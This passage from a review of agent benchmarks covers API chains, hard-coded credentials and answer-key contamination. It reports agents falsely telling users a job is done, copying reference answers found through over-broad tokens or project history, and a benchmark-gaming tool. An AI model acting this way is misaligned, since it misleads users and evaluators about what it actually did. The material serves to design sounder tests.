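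Naik and colleagues also recorded where runs went wrong. In one part of the benchmark, the agent answers questions by combining general operations such as filtering and sorting, with about four calls per question. GPT-5.5 had the right operations for 86.6% of these questions, the right argument names for 83.3%, the right argument values for 64.1% and the right final answer for 50.0%. The largest drop was at the argument values, though many of these values come from the user's question rather than an earlier call. *MCP-Atlas* likewise attributed only a small share of its failures to choosing the wrong tool.

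### Values that expire or must not change

Some values returned by one call work in a later call only under certain conditions. For example, a cloud storage service can issue a signed link that lets anyone who has it download a file. The service refuses the link if it has expired or if a character in the signed part has changed. Session tokens and the values that protect an OAuth login have similar rules. *ContractBench* calls these values observation contracts and tests whether agents respect them.

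If a service issues a value v at time t₀ with a lifetime of L seconds, it accepts a value v′ at time t only if

t₀ ≤ t < t₀ + L and hash(v′) = hash(v).

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of text, and changing any character in the text almost certainly changes the hash. An agent can use a link before its deadline but fail to keep its text intact, or the reverse. For example, fetching a fresh link resets the deadline but doesn't help if the agent's software cuts every link short.

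In a task that tests timing, the agent receives three links that expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes eight seconds. An agent that starts with the shortest deadline makes its requests at 0, 8 and 16 seconds, and all three work. If it leaves the ten-second link until last, it requests that link at 16 seconds, six seconds after it expired. In a task that tests copying, the signed part of the link has 256 characters, but the tool accepts only 200. The agent has to store the link and send a short reference to it, because the service will reject an incomplete copy.

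The software around the model can also damage a value. Some libraries change "%2F" in an address to "/", and other programs reorder parameters or insert line breaks into long tokens. *ContractBench* simulates five such changes, so the model isn't always the cause of a damaged link.

Of the benchmark's 33 tasks, five are listed as mainly about timing, five as mainly about exact copying and 23 as both. A simulated clock controls every deadline. The grader reads only the server's record of requests, so an agent can't pass by describing steps it never took. A reference program completed ten randomly varied versions of each task. The researchers ran each of 38 models three times per task, or 99 runs per model.

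| Model | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.1% |

These models are all several generations old, so current ones may do much better. Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by only three runs, equivalent to one task.

Opus 4.6, which had the top score, passed 25 tasks every time, failed seven every time and was inconsistent on only one. Its failure rate of about one in four therefore comes almost entirely from tasks it always failed. A company could rely on it for some of these patterns, such as signed downloads and cursor pagination, but would need another solution for others.

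All 14 models for which the researchers report per-task results failed the same four tasks. One of these tasks requires the agent to preserve an 8,192-byte link over a long conversation. The reference programs prove that a correct sequence of calls exists for every task, but they don't prove that the instructions give an agent enough information to find it. Some of the four tasks may therefore be unclear as well as difficult.

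GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5, even though the two models share the same base and differ only in later training. About half of GPT-5.1's 51 failures involved a wrong or altered value. Developers who upgrade can't assume that a newer model copies values as reliably as the old one.

A model can also score near zero because it stops trying too early. The four-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 made valid calls but stopped after one or two failed attempts, before any deadline or copying rule applied. It failed all 99 runs, while the nine-billion-parameter version passed 56.6%.

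The researchers also tried telling GPT-5.1 why it had failed. When they repeated 42 failed runs, eight passed with a correct explanation, six with no explanation and five with a wrong one. They consider the explanations a useful training signal, but a difference of three runs is too small to establish that.

A more dependable remedy is to keep values that are easy to miscopy out of the model's text. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) does this for large tables. Its tools save each result to a file and return the path, which the model passes to the next tool. The agent can still choose the wrong file, but it can't corrupt the contents by copying them.

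### Twenty subtasks in a row

APIFlow-Bench tests much longer jobs. Its 467 tasks come from 13 invented API environments, each with a storyline of up to 20 subtasks. Software generates the subtasks one at a time, starting each from the state left by a successful run of the previous one. Some early subtasks create an identifier that a later one must use. A subtask enters the benchmark only if a model solves it in at least three of ten attempts.

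Of the 467 tasks, 241 are single subtasks. The other 226 are chains, each made from the first two or more subtasks of an environment, up to all 20. The agent receives one instruction for the whole chain, centered on the last subtask. The grader checks the final answer, the final state of the systems and any earlier states that the result depends on.

Wan and colleagues ran 19 models five times on every task. They passed 92.9% of runs on single subtasks. On the eleven chains with 20 subtasks, the models passed 60.9% of runs, or 74.4% excluding the two chains that no model ever passed.

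It isn't obvious which of these two percentages is fairer. A reference solution passes both excluded chains, so they are possible. But their graders check intermediate steps that the agent's instruction doesn't mention, and Wan and colleagues leave open whether the models lacked the ability or the information. Including the chains may penalize agents for unclear instructions, but excluding tasks because models failed them is bound to raise the score.

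The number of passes and failures that Wan and colleagues report for particular chains allows a finer division.

| Chains with 20 subtasks | Runs | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that no model passed | 190 | 0 | 0% |
| Two that models rarely passed | 190 | 21 | 11.1% |
| The other seven | 665 | 615 | 92.5% |
| All eleven | 1,045 | 636 | 60.9% |

On seven of the eleven chains, the models did about as well as on single subtasks. The whole decline comes from the other four. Length alone therefore didn't make agents fail, but Wan and colleagues interpret the result to mean that a longer chain may be more likely to contain something that does. With only eleven chains, the average could change a lot if a new set were generated.

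Postman's *APIFlow-Bench 1.0 Leaderboard* has since grown to 24 models for these chains, with Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 tied for first at 72.7%. It includes no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model.

### What independent errors would predict

A common argument about long jobs says that small errors multiply. If an agent passes each of 20 subtasks with probabilities p₁ to p₂₀, and each outcome is independent of the others, its chance of passing all of them is

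p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀.

GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks on average. If failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains (0.949²⁰ ≈ 0.35). It passed 40 of 55 long-chain runs, or 72.7%. Ten of its 15 failures were on the two chains that no model passed. On the other nine, it passed 40 of 45 runs, or 88.9%.

Wan and colleagues repeated the calculation for all 19 models on those nine chains, using each model's separate pass rates in each environment. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual pass rates were both about 84%. For 20 subtasks, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. In the post that launched the benchmark, Wan and colleagues called compounding error "the core issue" in long workflows. In their paper, they reject the simple version of that claim, in which every step adds an independent risk.

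One of their two explanations is selective grading. A single subtask has its own checks, but a chain is graded only on its last subtask and any earlier results that affect that subtask, so an agent can pass a chain without completing every subtask. If only six of the 20 subtasks affected the grade and errors were independent, the expected pass rate would be 0.949⁶, or about 73%, almost exactly GPT-5.5's score.

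The number of calls supports this explanation. Passing runs on the 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 tool calls. Doing 20 subtasks separately would take at least 20 calls, so the agent in a typical passing run must have skipped some subtasks or handled several with one call.

The other explanation is that an agent that succeeds on one subtask is more likely to succeed on the next. For example, an agent might read the documentation correctly in 95% of its runs and pass every subtask, but misread it in the other 5% and fail every subtask. It would pass each subtask 95% of the time, and the whole chain just as often, whatever the chain's length. Real agents are less extreme, but one that has understood how an environment handles logins will probably manage the next login too.

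The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from selective grading, which is an artifact of the test, and how much from correlated success, which would be good news for anyone who wants to use agents for long jobs. A tester could find out by applying every subtask's full checks within the chain, or by building chains in which the last step needs the output of all the earlier ones.

The tests by Naik and Maekawa and their colleagues come closer to that second design, and neither found such an advantage. If GPT-5.5 answers 70.4% of single-call questions, two independent calls should succeed about 50% of the time, and it scored 52.4% on chains that averaged two calls. GPT-5 scored 72.5% with five functions. If each call were independent, it should have scored about 53% with ten and 28% with 20, but it reached only 38.2% and 15.0%. The longer tasks were also harder in other ways,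 such as having more values to keep track of, and the functions were artificial. Even so, GPT-5.5's 72.7% on APIFlow-Bench doesn't justify expecting an agent to complete 20 steps when every step has to be right. It also doesn't show that agents notice and repair their mistakes, because an agent can pass without repairing a mistake in a subtask that the grader ignores.

### Failing at the last step

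The 19 models failed 219 runs on the longest chains, excluding the two chains that no model passed. In 169 of these runs (77%), the data in the simulated systems passed every check and only the final answer was wrong or incomplete. The agents asked for clarification or reported that they were blocked in only seven.

Wan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the expired-token ticket "stn-12". In an invented example, two agents obtain the correct reading, 63.5. One returns it with its reference identifier in the required fields. The other writes that the reading is about 63.5 and leaves out the identifier, so it fails although it had everything it needed.

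Leaving out the identifier is a real failure, because the user asked for it. But the grader requires named fields, so it would also fail an agent that gave both values correctly in an ordinary sentence. The format would matter to a program that reads the fields, but hardly to a person. The 77% includes both these cases and wrong numbers, so it doesn't measure how often users would have received a useless answer.

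Two environments account for 167 of the 169 failures in which a wrong answer was the only problem, so this is not a general weakness at the end of long jobs. They are the two rarely passed chains in the table. One accounts for 90 of these failures, with only four passes in 95 runs. The other, an authentication chain, accounts for 77. In the remaining seven environments, the models failed 50 runs, and a wrong answer was the only problem in just two of them.

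The authentication chain at least seems fair. In the results by ability on Postman's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 passed it in all five attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four, while 11 of the 19 models never passed it. Something about its final answer separates the models, and a researcher could use the published records of the runs to find out what. A test needs some chains like this one to detect the problem, but a test made up only of them would make agents look unable to deliver results.

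The last step was also a weak point in *VAKRA*, whose chains were much shorter. When a chain ended with an API call, Naik and colleagues traced about 40% to 45% of the larger models' errors to failures to extract the answer correctly or base it on the data. An agent can make such an error by copying the wrong field from the right record.

### Reporting success after a failure

When agents failed on AutomationBench, they usually did the reverse, leaving the wrong data in the systems and telling the user that the job was done. Shepard and Salimans found such false reports in 72% of Claude Opus 4.7's failed runs, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

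These models failed at least 90% of the tasks, so their reports of success were weak evidence that they had passed. Opus 4.7 passed 9.9% of all runs and falsely reported success in about 65% (72% of the 90.1% that failed). Even if it reported success every time it passed, only about 13% of its reports of success would be true. The same calculation gives about 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9% for GPT-5.4.

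Today's best models pass more than half of these tasks, so their reports must be more reliable overall, but they may be no less likely than earlier models to claim success when they fail. If an agent passed 56% of tasks and still claimed success in 91% of its failures, about 58% of its reports of success would be true, so the user would still have to check every job.

Many of these failures happened when models had to repeat a task for each item in a list. Given 12 emails or eight sales leads to process, models often handled some of them correctly and then wrote a summary as if they had finished. They also paraphrased text they were supposed to include exactly. In the invoice job, an agent might fetch names for 50 of the 60 customers, post a table with 50 rows and report that it covers all unpaid invoices.

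An agent can make a false report without lying. It may have no reason to doubt its work if it missed an obscure policy email, but if it stopped after 50 customers, it could have noticed by comparing two numbers. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to check whether the agent had already seen evidence of its mistake.

In Artificial Analysis's tests, Grok 4.3 took the fewest turns, 13 per task, and scored below models that worked for longer. Artificial Analysis considers this consistent with stopping too soon. But Claude Opus 4.8 took only 14 turns and came within a tenth of a point of the top score. It made 35 tool calls in those turns by sending several at once, so the number of turns is a poor indicator of whether an agent has finished.

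Zapier explains that AutomationBench's grader ignores the agent's reply, so the score doesn't measure false reports. An agent that updates every record correctly and then gives the user a wrong total would pass. APIFlow-Bench would fail that agent, but it wasn't designed to count how often agents claim success after a failure. A tester can measure both problems in one job by asking the agent to state what it did in a form that a program can check. In the invoice job, the agent could report how many invoices it read, how many customers they belong to, and the grand total. The tester would compare these numbers with the billing service's records and, separately, with the table in the chat channel.

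## Hard-coded credentials and hand-copied data

An agent can post a correct table of unpaid invoices with a program that never contacts the billing service. Suppose it delivers this script for the invoice job:

```python
from chat_client import post_message

CHAT_KEY = "chat_live_7Qm2xV9dR4"
CHANNEL = "C-4471"

TOTALS = {
    "Alder Foods": 4120.00,
    "Birch Travel": 310.50,
    # 58 more customers
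}

table = "\n".join(f"{name}: {owed:.2f}" for name, owed in TOTALS.items())
post_message(key=CHAT_KEY, channel=CHANNEL, text=table)
```

The first two values are the key for the chat service and the channel's internal identifier. The list below them contains what each of the 60 customers owes, in euros. These values are all correct today, so the script posts the right table and passes a grader that checks the channel. If the company replaces the key, the chat service will return a 401. If a customer gets a new invoice, the script will post that customer's old total without any error.

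Programmers call values like these hard-coded because they are part of the program itself. A literal key and a pasted list both weaken a test because each supplies in advance a value that the program should obtain when it runs.

Some values belong in the code, such as the number of cents in a euro, which won't change. To decide whether a value should be looked up instead, a tester can ask whether it could be different next month or for another company. The channel identifier should also be looked up because every company has its own, although it may stay the same for years.

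### What each kind of help leaves to test

One proper way to give a program a key is through configuration, for example as an environment variable, a named setting that the computer passes to the program when it starts. A person still chose the key beforehand, but the program reads it at run time, so nobody has to edit the code when the key changes.

Official examples don't always keep keys out of the code. The Python example in Stripe's instructions for its agent toolkit has a placeholder for the key in the code itself, while the TypeScript example reads the key from an environment variable. An agent that follows the Python example closely will hard-code its key.

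Configuration is one of five common ways in which a value gets into a run without the agent's program fetching it.

| How the value got there | What the run still tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The tester supplies a key through configuration | Using the key, and all later steps | Obtaining a key |
| The agent writes a key into its code | Using the key while it remains valid | Switching to a new key, and keeping the key secret |
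| A person logs in or gives consent | Requesting suitable access, then using and renewing the token | Completing the login |
| A person copies data from one system to another | Whatever the agent does with the data afterwards | Finding, logging in to and reading the first system |
| The agent retypes data from an earlier response | Finding, logging in to and reading the system once | Passing the data on by program, so that the job can run again |

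It is acceptable to supply a key through configuration or to ask a person for consent that only a person should give. But both narrow what the test measures, so the tester should report them with the score.

Having a person copy the data removes far more of the job. The invoice job takes 67 calls, of which 65 go to the billing service. If a colleague pastes the finished totals into the conversation, the agent only has to find the channel and post a message. A pass would then be almost no evidence that the agent can find APIs or read all the data it needs.

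An agent that reads all four pages and retypes the totals has done much more, but it can still make copying mistakes, as *ContractBench* found with long links. If it copies each total correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 60 right about 94% of the time (0.999⁶⁰).

### Recording what people did

The list in the script looks the same whether the agent retyped it or a person pasted it in. To tell which happened, the tester needs a log of every human action, including what the agent asked for and what the person gave it.

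*Agent Usability Test* (2026), a small project, shows how to keep such a log. In March 2026, it had Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each work through six tasks with Stripe: evaluating the service, setting up an account, making a test payment, handling errors, cleaning up and reflecting on the experience. Neither model could create the account, so a person registered, verified the email address and gave the agent a test key. The project recorded the account setup as "Escalated" and the other five tasks as "Completed".

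This is fairer than recording a pass or a fail. A pass would credit the agents with an account that a person had created, and a fail would penalize them for something they couldn't do, since Stripe requires a person to verify a new account. Once they had the key, Opus completed the payment in five calls and Sonnet in six, without a wrong call. The extra call was Sonnet's own check that the payment had gone through.

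According to the log, Opus handed over because the harness blocked it from using financial websites, and Sonnet did so because its browser extension was not connected. The runs therefore don't show whether either model could have filled in the registration form.

A helpful person can also fix an agent's mistakes without anyone noticing. Both models gave instructions for Stripe's older test mode, although Stripe now recommends a newer kind of test environment. Stripe's website offered the newer one, but the person followed the agents' instructions, as the project's rules required. Someone using their own judgment might have accepted the offer, and the outdated advice would not have affected the run.

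### Changing the data and running the script again

The most direct way to test for a value fixed in the script is to change the value's source and run the script again. For example, the tester might tell the agent that the script must keep working as the data change, read its credentials and channel from configuration, and work for other companies. After the agent delivers the script, the tester changes either the data, the credentials, the channel or the company, and runs the script without the agent. The tester then restores the original state before the next test.

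| Change | What a sound program does | What the example script does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Posts the correct totals | Posts the correct totals |
| Replace the chat key, in the service and in the configuration | Posts the correct totals | Gets a 401 and posts nothing |
| Add an unpaid invoice of €250 for Alder Foods | Posts €4,370 for Alder Foods | Posts €4,120 |
| Add 61 unpaid invoices, which start a fifth page | Reads the fifth page and posts the new totals | Posts the old totals |
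| Revoke the billing credential without replacing it | Reports that it can't read the invoices | Posts the old totals |
| Switch the configuration to a second company's accounts | Posts the second company's totals in its channel | Posts the first company's totals in the first company's channel |

Replacing the key detects only a hard-coded key. An agent could fix that and still post a pasted list of invoices, so the tester also has to change the invoices. Adding one invoice is enough to detect a pasted list, but it doesn't test whether the program can handle a longer list. A program that always fetches exactly four pages would work until there were more than 400 invoices, so the tester adds 61 to the existing 340, making 401.

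When the tester revokes the billing credential, a sound program can't do the job and should report the problem. The example script still posts its table, which proves that it doesn't depend on the billing service. A tester who only looked for successful runs would miss this.

The second account tests all three hard-coded values at once, but a failure doesn't show which one caused it. The script sends its message with the old key to the old channel and gets a 200 status code, so a grader that checked only that code would pass it. The grader should check the second company's channel, where no message has arrived.

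The tester should also test a known working program with the same changes. If that program fails after the tester replaces the key, the new key may be invalid or the configuration may be wrong, and the agent's script would have failed for the same reason.

A pasted answer can survive a rerun by luck when there are few possible answers. Suppose the job were only to report whether any customer owes more than €5,000. If a fixed answer is still correct after each independent change with probability q, it survives k reruns with probability

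qᵏ.

If q is 1/2, a script that always answers "no" passes all five reruns about 3% of the time. When the answer is a list of 60 exact totals, one well-chosen change to the data is enough to show that a script is returning a fixed list.

Testers need to force the key change because many keys keep working for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of a set of leaked credentials that were valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier, even though their owners had good reason to replace them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers. Just over half of them (53%) depended on long-lived keys or personal tokens, while OAuth accounted for 8.5%. OAuth access tokens usually expire soon enough that a hard-coded one fails without the tester's help.

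If the agent does the job through its own tool calls and leaves no program, the tester can only repeat the whole run with changed data. This exposes totals that came from the prompt or an earlier run, but not retyping, because the agent reads the new invoices and retypes their totals each time.

### Searching the code

Rerunning a program shows that it depends on a fixed value, but not always which one. A tester can search the code for suspicious literals to find it.

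Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, used such a search when they asked agents to reproduce the tables in 48 social-science papers. The agents received the original data and a description of the methods, and had to write a program for each table. In early versions, the agents could also see the published results and often copied them. The researchers then withheld the results and audited the programs for statistics written in as literal numbers instead of computed from the data. In a second audit, they checked which files and web addresses each agent had opened, and they repeated any run in which they found a leak. They conclude from the two audits that the reported results come from real computation.

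*TestJack* (2026) describes a more mechanical check for coding benchmarks. The auditor extracts all numbers and strings from the agent's code and from the tests, lists those that appear in both, and judges each match by hand. A zero or a standard error message is usually harmless, but an exact expected result is not. In the example script, all 60 totals would match the grader's expected values. The channel identifier would match too, but using it may be fine if the task gave it to the agent.

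Hard-coded values can also come from the model's memory. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a run in which the model wrote an application's secret key into its code without looking for it. Two other models reviewed the run, and both flagged the key. According to one review, the key hadn't appeared in the prompt or in any tool's output and came from the model's prior knowledge of a public vulnerability. A search of the code would have found the key but not where it came from, so the tester also needs the record of the run.

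According to *Argus* (2025), rule-based software that scans code for secrets looks mainly for fixed prefixes, such as the "AKIA" at the start of some Amazon keys, and other distinctive patterns. A scanner set to look for the prefix "chat_live_" would find the key in the example script, but not the pasted totals.

Testers can find a leaked key more easily than a general scanner can because they know which key they issued. They can search for that exact string, and for common encodings of it, in the code and anywhere else the agent might have left it. Chen and colleagues note that existing detectors miss credentials in plain-language instructions and in printed output that goes to the model. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that a secret may appear in temporary output that no file preserves, so the tester has to capture that output during the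 run.

The harness can also store secrets in the folder around an agent's code, even when the code itself contains none. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in public copies of the settings file that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses for this feature. Apiiro found another 1,160 in older versions of files, shared settings and saved agent conversations.

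### How common hard-coded secrets are

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new hard-coded secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in the previous year. But the number of commits (saved sets of changes) grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

Commits made with Claude Code had a leak rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. The comparison doesn't show whether the agent or a person wrote the leaked keys, so it can't establish that the agent hard-codes keys twice as often as people do. GitGuardian acknowledges that people decide which changes to accept and publish. People may also use coding agents more often for projects that connect to outside services, which need more keys. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

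A controlled test could answer the question better. The tester would give several agents the same integration task and the same key in an environment variable, then count how many copy the key into a file. Half the runs could include a documentation example with a literal key, to measure how often agents imitate it.

GitGuardian says that popular setup guides for MCP often recommend putting keys directly into configuration files. It found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files, 2,117 of which were valid. A program that reads its key from such a file would pass every rerun in the table above, but the key still leaks if the agent publishes the file with the code. The tester should therefore check which files the agent shares as well as how the program gets its key.

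### One table or a reusable program

Copying data by hand can be sensible for a one-off job. A manager who wants today's totals before a meeting needs a correct table and may never run the script again. Making the script handle new keys, extra pages and other accounts would take time without benefiting the manager. On this view, an agent that retypes 60 totals correctly should pass, because the result is what matters.

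Research on spreadsheets supports the opposite view for work that other people will reuse. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) had more than 18 agents build financial models, which are spreadsheets that project a company's future results from assumptions about growth, interest and costs. Managers change the assumptions to see how the results change. If an agent has pasted in the results instead of writing formulas, the numbers stay the same whatever the managers enter.

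The agents built into Excel often pasted in values, as did ChatGPT Pro. These values were usually correct, so the agents could evidently do the calculations elsewhere. In one trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, Claude's web version filled the output columns with numbers it had calculated outside the spreadsheet. A grader that compared only the values would have passed this output.

Yen and colleagues used a language model to judge the formulas as well as the values. The model detected the hard-coded values in all five spreadsheets where the researchers had planted them. Across all criteria, its judgments matched 92% of 408 expert assessments of agents' work.

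Another of their examples shows why even someone who needs an answer only once might want the calculation too. An agent added up figures for the wrong quarters but got the expected answer because the quarterly numbers were so similar. Someone who saw only the answer couldn't have known that the method was wrong. Changing the quarterly figures and recalculating would probably have exposed the error, just as a new invoice exposes the pasted totals. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) judges spreadsheets partly on whether they still work after large changes to their assumptions, such as halved revenue or a valuation date twelve months later.

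Both views are reasonable for data, depending on what the user asked for. If the user said "Post today's totals", they want a result, and the grader should compare the table with the billing service's records. If they said "Write a program that posts the totals every Monday, for any of our companies", they want something reusable, which only reruns can test. When the instruction is ambiguous, an agent that pasted its totals and failed a rerun may have understood the job differently from the tester.

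The argument for copying is weaker for keys. Totals pasted into a forgotten script do little harm beyond going out of date, but a key left there may still give access to the company's chat service years later. Even in a one-off job, the agent should read the key from configuration, which takes one extra line of code.

### Stripe's integration benchmark

Stripe's benchmark requires agents to write reusable software. Liang and Ho's *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* describes 11 environments, each with a codebase, databases, scripts and test keys for Stripe's API. Some tasks involve only the server side, such as moving data or upgrading to a new version of the API. Others also include a web page, where the agent has to make a test purchase. The third group, the "gym" tasks, are exercises on one part of Stripe's product.

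Most graders are ordinary code that runs the finished software by calling its API, operating its web pages or both. Some also inspect records in Stripe's test system. For example, after a test purchase, the grader can check that Stripe has a matching record of a successful checkout.

These checks would catch some fixed values but miss others. If an agent invented a purchase identifier, the grader would find no successful checkout in Stripe's records. If the agent's software always returned the same customer data, the grader could catch this by asking about a customer the agent hadn't seen.

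Software with a hard-coded key would work during grading because the key is still valid. Liang and Ho describe no step that replaces the key or moves the software to a second account. Stripe's record of a successful checkout doesn't prove that the agent made the purchase, since a person could have filled in the same form. This isn't a serious worry in an automated test, but anyone who repeats the tasks with a person present should log what that person does.

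In one of the gym tasks, the agent sees 20 ready-made payment pages and has to give the API calls that would produce them. Copying from the screen is not enough, because the pages show which products a customer is buying but the calls need the products' internal identifiers, which the agent has to look up through another API. Agents got more than 80% of the parameters right.

Liang and Ho also describe agents whose checks were too weak. After upgrading some server software, a few agents tested it with a customer identifier that didn't exist. Stripe returned a 400 error, and the agents took this as evidence that the software worked. The error suggested that the software could reach Stripe, but it didn't show that a request about a real customer would return the right data. In a better run, the agent wrote scripts to create test customers and tested the software with those.

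Claude Opus 4.5 scored an average of 92% on four tasks with both a server and a web page, and GPT-5.2 scored 73% on two gym tasks. Because the tasks differ, the scores don't show which model is better. InfoQ's *Stripe Benchmark Shows AI Agents Build Integrations but Struggle with Validation* (2026) notes that Stripe publishes no overall success rate. Practitioners quoted there say that many evaluations still leave out retries, idempotency and mistakes about what a credential permits.

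Newer models do better on a similar test from another payment company. Paddle (2026) ran 17 models on ten integration tasks in July 2026. The leading group, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, averaged 97% without added guidance and 99% with Paddle's instructions. The graders check for the correct API methods, correct parameters and working code. A program with a hard-coded key could meet all three criteria, so a model could score near 100% even if its programs would stop working when the key changed.

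An older case shows why testers should also read some of the passing runs. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) includes "OpenAI API Proxy", the hardest of three main agentic tasks. The agent had to write a web server that passes requests to a language model and authenticates them through the Bitcoin network. The o1 models occasionally passed the automated grader on this task and on another that involved running the language model Mistral 7B on a server. OpenAI inspected every passing run by hand, found that major parts of each task were missing, and did not count the passes.

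In several runs of the second task, the agent used an easier model instead of Mistral 7B. OpenAI doesn't specify what the proxies lacked, so they aren't evidence of hard-coding. But a proxy that accepts one payment reference written into its code would pass any grader that sends only that reference. A tester could expose it by also sending a request with a different valid payment, which the proxy should accept, and one with no payment, which it should refuse.

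## Answer keys within the agent's reach

To grade the invoice job, a tester needs a list of the correct totals. Suppose the tester saves that list on the machine where the agent runs, a few folders away from the instructions. The agent looks through the folders for the billing service's documentation, finds the list and posts all 60 totals to the chat channel. The table it posts is correct, but the agent never contacted the billing service.

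Hamin and Edelman (2025), in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call this solution contamination. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. They define it as the agent using information that the tester didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates. Unlike with memorization, the agent reads the answer during the run, so even a benchmark published after the model's release is vulnerable.

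At a real company, a colleague might already have added up the invoices and saved the table in a shared folder. An agent that found the table, checked its date and used it would be doing the job well. A grader's list of expected results is different because a real company wouldn't have one.

### Why discovery tasks invite this shortcut

The customer-service agent in τ-bench has about 15 tools and few places to look, but an agent that has to find an undocumented endpoint lists folders, reads configuration files, follows links and searches for anything that mentions the service. These are also good ways to find an answer key, and a tester can't forbid them without stopping the agent from doing what the task is meant to test.

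Keyword search can make the problem worse. A benchmark's answer file usually contains the questions too, often word for word. If an agent searches for the wording of its task, that file may match better than the documentation, which describes the service in other terms.

| Where the answer is | How an agent might reach it in the invoice job |
|---|---|
| A file on the agent's machine | It looks for documentation and opens the tester's list |
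| A public download link in the setup files | It reads how the tester installed the service and follows the link |
| A public dataset or code repository | It searches the web for help and finds the published benchmark |
| A private repository that its credential can open | It lists everything its token can read |
| The harness's own prompt | It reads a worked example that contains the answer |

CAISI found a case of the first kind in its own tests, when agents discovered the solution to a security puzzle that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Similarly, the coding benchmark SWE-bench's official copies of some projects still contained the fixes that agents were supposed to write. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), a model trained on such copies tended to look up the fix instead of writing it, since a pass earned the same reward either way. The AI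 company Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that all four coding benchmarks the company used exposed reference solutions to some degree, through leftover project history or web search.

### A token that opened the benchmark's own repository

*SlackBench* (Li, Mao et al., 2026) describes a case in which the agent's credential was the problem. The benchmark has 140 questions about research projects in a workspace on Slack, a workplace chat service. The workspace has 15 channels and about 3,000 messages, with links to 14 GitHub code repositories and nine Google Docs. To find out which version of a program a team used, for example, an agent may have to read a conversation and then check the code.

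During development, the researchers gave agents a private GitHub token. The token also granted access to the SlackBench repository, which contained every question and reference answer. Some agents went directly to that repository and retrieved the answers.

Li and colleagues call these cases rare and give no count. Since the cases date from development, they probably didn't affect the published scores, but even a few in the scored runs could change a close ranking. The overall score averages four categories, the largest of which has 58 questions, and each result averages three runs. One answer taken from a key in that category, in one run, would add 1/(58 × 4 × 3), or about 0.14 percentage points, which is more than the 0.07 points between second and third place.

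In response, the researchers decided not to publish the full set of reference answers, though other researchers can get it on request. This prevents future agents from finding the full set on the public web, but it wouldn't stop an agent whose token opens the private repository. In the setup described for the main experiments, the agent has read-only GitHub tools for searching public repositories. Limiting the tools to public repositories addresses the original problem, provided that the token behind them has no wider access. The read-only restriction doesn't help, because an agent only has to read an answer key to copy it.

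A token's scope can therefore be too wide for the test even when it is reasonable for the job. A researcher's assistant might well need access to all of a team's private repositories, so the mistake was to keep the answer key in one of them.

### Agents that looked up the benchmark

The largest of these log studies is the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), who ran nine models from 2025 or earlier on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They then used language models to search some of the logs for shortcuts and other behavior that doesn't show up in a score, and checked a sample of the results by hand.

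An analysis of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks found eight cases of an agent obtaining the reference answer on AssistantBench, which asks agents to answer practical questions by browsing the web. The agents found the answer either in the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, or in a research paper. These cases make up about 0.5% of all the runs, but a larger share of the AssistantBench runs.

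Kapoor and colleagues also discovered from the logs that an agent supplied with τ-bench had actual test tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. They had already paid for the runs and had to exclude that agent from their results. The tasks were there because of a human mistake, not because the agent had looked for them, so restricting its access would not have helped.

Rates were similarly low in CAISI's older logs. Agents passed by finding solutions online in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and by looking up newer code in 0.1% of runs on a version of SWE-bench. Hamin and Edelman describe these as lower bounds, because their search tool may have missed cases.

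The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 relied on the shortcut much more. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it copied roughly a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from the projects' history. Without those answers, its claimed score of 81.4% would fall to about 61%.

### What an audit found to be possible

Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for weaknesses in a benchmark before anyone runs it. BenchJack reads the benchmark's code, records its flaws and tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. To get that score, it may use only information and actions available to an ordinary agent during a test.

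The researchers audited ten popular benchmarks and found 219 flaws, which they sorted into eight classes. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. Two of the classes concern what an agent can reach. "Answers shipped with the test" was one of the main flaws in two benchmarks, WebArena for web browsing and MLE-Bench for machine learning. "Excessive permissions" covers access that the task doesn't require, such as an unrestricted internet connection. It was not a main flaw in any of the ten, and Wang and colleagues note that such access may be harmless unless there is something useful to find. SlackBench had both flaws together.

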